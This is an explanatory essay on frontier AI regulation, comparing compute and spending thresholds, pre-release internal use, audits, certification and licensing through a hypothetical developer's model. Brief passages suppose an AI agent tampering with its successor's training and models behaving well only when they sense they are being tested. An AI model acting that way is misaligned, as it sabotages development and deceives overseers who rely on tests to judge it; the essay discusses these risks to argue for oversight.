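A law on frontier AI must define which models it covers, and most lawmakers have done so by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before there is a model to test. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

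The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10²⁶, so a model between the two thresholds would be covered by the EU rules but not the state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, whereas the state thresholds are fixed.

That boundary now misses some of the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and that this is bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring the largest data centres.

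A developer with one model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute remains a frontier developer under the state's law, but the law does not require it to publish a report on a new model below the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported the law and has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

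OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a better model, but later training can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit based on loss alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

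### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who also proposed the scheme of private regulators, had argued against compute thresholds a year and a half earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The paper cites o1-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at programming and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models like it also do better with more time to work on an answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

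Training compute is also hard to define. A law has to settle whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data. A harder case is when a developer uses a covered model to find a training method that needs less computing, then uses that method to build a new model below the threshold. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a developer could design its models to stay just under the threshold.

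Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. The law could then cover everything a company does that creates risk, including how it protects research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. They compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. They leave open how strict the duties should be, so their approach could support anything from a reporting rule to a licence for the company.

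The most serious objection to a spending threshold is that spending is also a stand-in for danger. Being first to a new capability may cost billions, but followers usually pay less. If a 40-person company used known methods to train a model as capable as last year's best for $30 million, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it.

Spending also needs a definition. A video platform may spend billions on software that picks the next clip, which has little to do with biological weapons, and a developer could move some of its research into a partner company. If a law covers only the company, regulators can also miss a dangerous product. For example, Boeing was an approved manufacturer when it built the 737 MAX. Ball and Ramakrishnan would partly address this last problem by allowing requirements for particular models within the wider regime.

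The best trigger for safety duties is probably a combination of measures. California combines two, but most duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either. A law would leave fewer gaps if it applied to any company that spends above a set amount, or to anyone whose model shows a listed dangerous ability. In terms of coverage, it is better to regulate the company and make a check on each important model one of the requirements.

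### Models at work before release

Frontier developers use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company increasingly uses AI to build the next version of its AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay.

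This internal use can last for months. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, according to its chief executive, whose account appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. Four months is longer than one of METR's doubling periods, so by the time an official approves a release, the developer may already be using something better. During internal use, a thief could copy the weights, or an AI agent could tamper with the training of its successor.

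Internal use also seems to speed up development. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that share very uncertain.

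A licence required only for public release comes too late to address these risks. A licence would be more useful after training, since no one can test the model before then, but before the model gets wide access to the developer's own systems. Kaplan proposes a delay at about this point, before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a delay of this kind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. It also wants Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company follows the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

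Both objections are sound, but they support outside supervision more than they weigh against the delay. An examiner with access to the company's computer logs could see which model did which job. An ISO auditor could check the same logs if the company's certificate covered internal use, but would normally do so only once a year. The timing is a reason to prefer a supervisor who is there all year and has the power to restrict internal use.

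### Test results that may mislead

Whoever controls that step needs evidence about the model, and tests can mislead. They can underestimate what a model can do if, for instance, testers give it ten minutes for a problem and a customer later gives it ten hours or connects it to better tools. They can also fail to show how a model will behave when it doesn't think it's being tested. Anthropic's larger recent models scored better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, but Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being tested makes this result harder to interpret.

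Licensing is most vulnerable to models that behave well only during testing, because official approval of such a model would falsely reassure the public. A regulator can reduce the danger by requiring safeguards that would still help if the test results were wrong, such as monitoring the model's actions and limiting what it can access.

A management system can help somewhat here by requiring a developer to record how much time and which tools the model had in each test. An outsider can then see how hard the testers tried, but still can't judge from the records alone whether that effort was enough.

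### Who can judge the evidence

METR's study of the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic shows how much effort an outside judgement takes. Four researchers spent 11 weeks with the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw internal data and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Even then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

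Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the study was published, out of concern that the details could help other developers speed up. That concern is fair, but outsiders cannot check the result without the evidence. For example, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The public cannot tell whether they or METR are closer to the truth.

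METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. By comparing these with the public version, it found that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A certification auditor trained mainly in management systems would probably have missed this.

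METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which it could presumably withdraw. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the much stricter independence of bank examiners.

The shortage of expertise is a reason to put the few competent people where they can see the most and to give them a legal right to be there. They could work for a public body or for an evaluator that a public body appoints. The shortage is not by itself a reason for a government licence, because an authority without specialists would have to rely on the developer's explanations, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's.

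### Ten companies and no settled science

Certification exists partly because no government could inspect every company that needs checking. But Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

With so few developers, a regulator could afford to supervise each one directly. If it assigned 20 examiners to each of ten developers, at a total cost of $400,000 a year per examiner, it would spend $80 million a year, or eight times the budget of the government's present testing unit. That is $8 million per developer, or 1.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's main duties begin. The developers could pay through a common fund, so that none of them paid its own examiners.

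Having few companies to supervise can also create conflicts of interest. An examiner who knows frontier AI well has perhaps ten obvious future employers, and she may be inspecting one of them. Rules on changing jobs would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The small number of developers weakens the case for standards written by broad consensus. Such standards are most useful when thousands of buyers and sellers who have never met need common requirements. A regulator supervising ten companies can instruct each one directly.

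A standards committee also has little settled knowledge to write down. Ziosi and colleagues note that the science of frontier AI changes too fast for a stable consensus. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. A regulator that can revise its rules every few months is better placed to act early than a committee that needs years. An international standard would still be useful for practices that change slowly, such as keeping records, protecting staff who report problems and assigning responsibility.

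### One release under four regimes

Suppose a developer called Tarn finishes training a model, Tarn 5, on 1 February, and its staff start using it at once. On 20 February the company tests whether Tarn 5 could help novices make a biological weapon. In a harmless laboratory exercise, novices complete 25% of the steps without the model and 45% with it. Tarn's own rules require stronger safeguards at 50%.

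One of Tarn's engineers objects that the testers did not let the model search the scientific literature, although customers will be able to use it with search. She repeats the exercise with a few people and search turned on, and they complete 60% of the steps. Her manager thinks the group was too small for the result to count and keeps the planned release date of 1 May.

Under ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the auditor next visits in November. If she samples this test, she can check whether Tarn followed its own procedure and recorded the engineer's objection. She may report a nonconformity, which Tarn must correct, but by then Tarn 5 has been on sale for six months, and it stays on sale. The public learns only whether the certificate is still valid.

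Under a framework law like New York's, the first result becomes public on 1 May, when Tarn publishes a summary of its risk assessment. Readers see that 45% is below 50%. By then, the state has probably received a summary of the risks from internal use. Tarn doesn't have to include the engineer's result in either document, but she can report it to the state if she believes there is a serious danger. Leaving search out of the tests would break a rule only if Tarn had promised to test its models with the tools customers would have, in which case the attorney general could seek a penalty.

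A mandatory independent audit like the one in Illinois entitles the auditor to see the unredacted records. She starts in September, finds the engineer's note and describes it in her report. In October the state gets a redacted copy and the public gets a summary. Tarn now has a strong reason to repeat the test properly, but the auditor can't make it withdraw the model. Forcing a withdrawal would require an additional power, such as the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act.

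Under licensing, Tarn applies on 1 March and has to wait for permission. The authority runs its own test with search turned on and refuses permission on 20 April because the result, 58%, is above its 50% limit. Tarn adds a filter that blocks the dangerous help, the authority tests again, and the model goes on sale on 12 June, six weeks late.

| Regime | Who learns that search makes the model more dangerous, and when | Who can say no to the release |
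|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The auditor, in November, if she samples this test | Only Tarn |
| Framework law | The state, if the engineer reports it | Only Tarn |
| Mandatory independent audit | The auditor in September, then the state and perhaps the public in October | Only Tarn, unless the law adds an emergency power |
| Licence | The authority, by 20 April | The authority |

The licence does best in this story because the authority ran its own test and had its own limit. If the authority had only read Tarn's application, it would have seen 45% and approved the model. If the engineer's small group had been misleading and the authority had repeated her mistake, the public would have waited six weeks for a safe model.

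None of the four regimes, as described, stops Tarn's staff from using the model between 1 February and the release. Examiners who worked at the company could have heard about the engineer's result in February. If Tarn had used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the certificate would still have applied, but New York and Illinois would not have treated the model as a frontier model, and a licensing law with the same threshold would not have required an application.

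### The same four regimes for a removals firm

A removals firm with 200 employees might rent a model to answer customers' emails and estimate prices. The model could quote £400 for a job that costs £900, or reveal to a stranger when a family's house will be empty.

ISO/IEC 42001 suits this firm fairly well. The standard would require the firm to put somebody in charge of the model, restrict access to moving dates, track wrong quotes and fix their causes. A yearly audit is usually enough because the firm's use of AI changes slowly, but the firm should repeat its checks whenever the supplier replaces the model. A large employer that hires the firm to relocate staff might ask for the certificate. If no customer does, the firm could follow the standard without paying for the audit.

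The framework laws put no duties on the firm because it does not develop frontier models, and the Illinois audit does not apply to it either. The firm can read the developer's published report, but the report deals with catastrophes and does not help with quotes. If legislators extended such audits to every company that uses AI, most of them would pay an auditor to look into harms that consumer and data protection law already covers.

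Requiring the removals firm to get a licence would be far out of proportion, because its mistakes are mostly small and a court can order it to compensate a customer. If officials spent two weeks on each application, 100,000 companies would keep more than 4,000 officials busy for a year, and the firm might wait months for permission to use AI to answer its email. Licensing makes more sense for uses with serious consequences, such as diagnosing tumours from scans.
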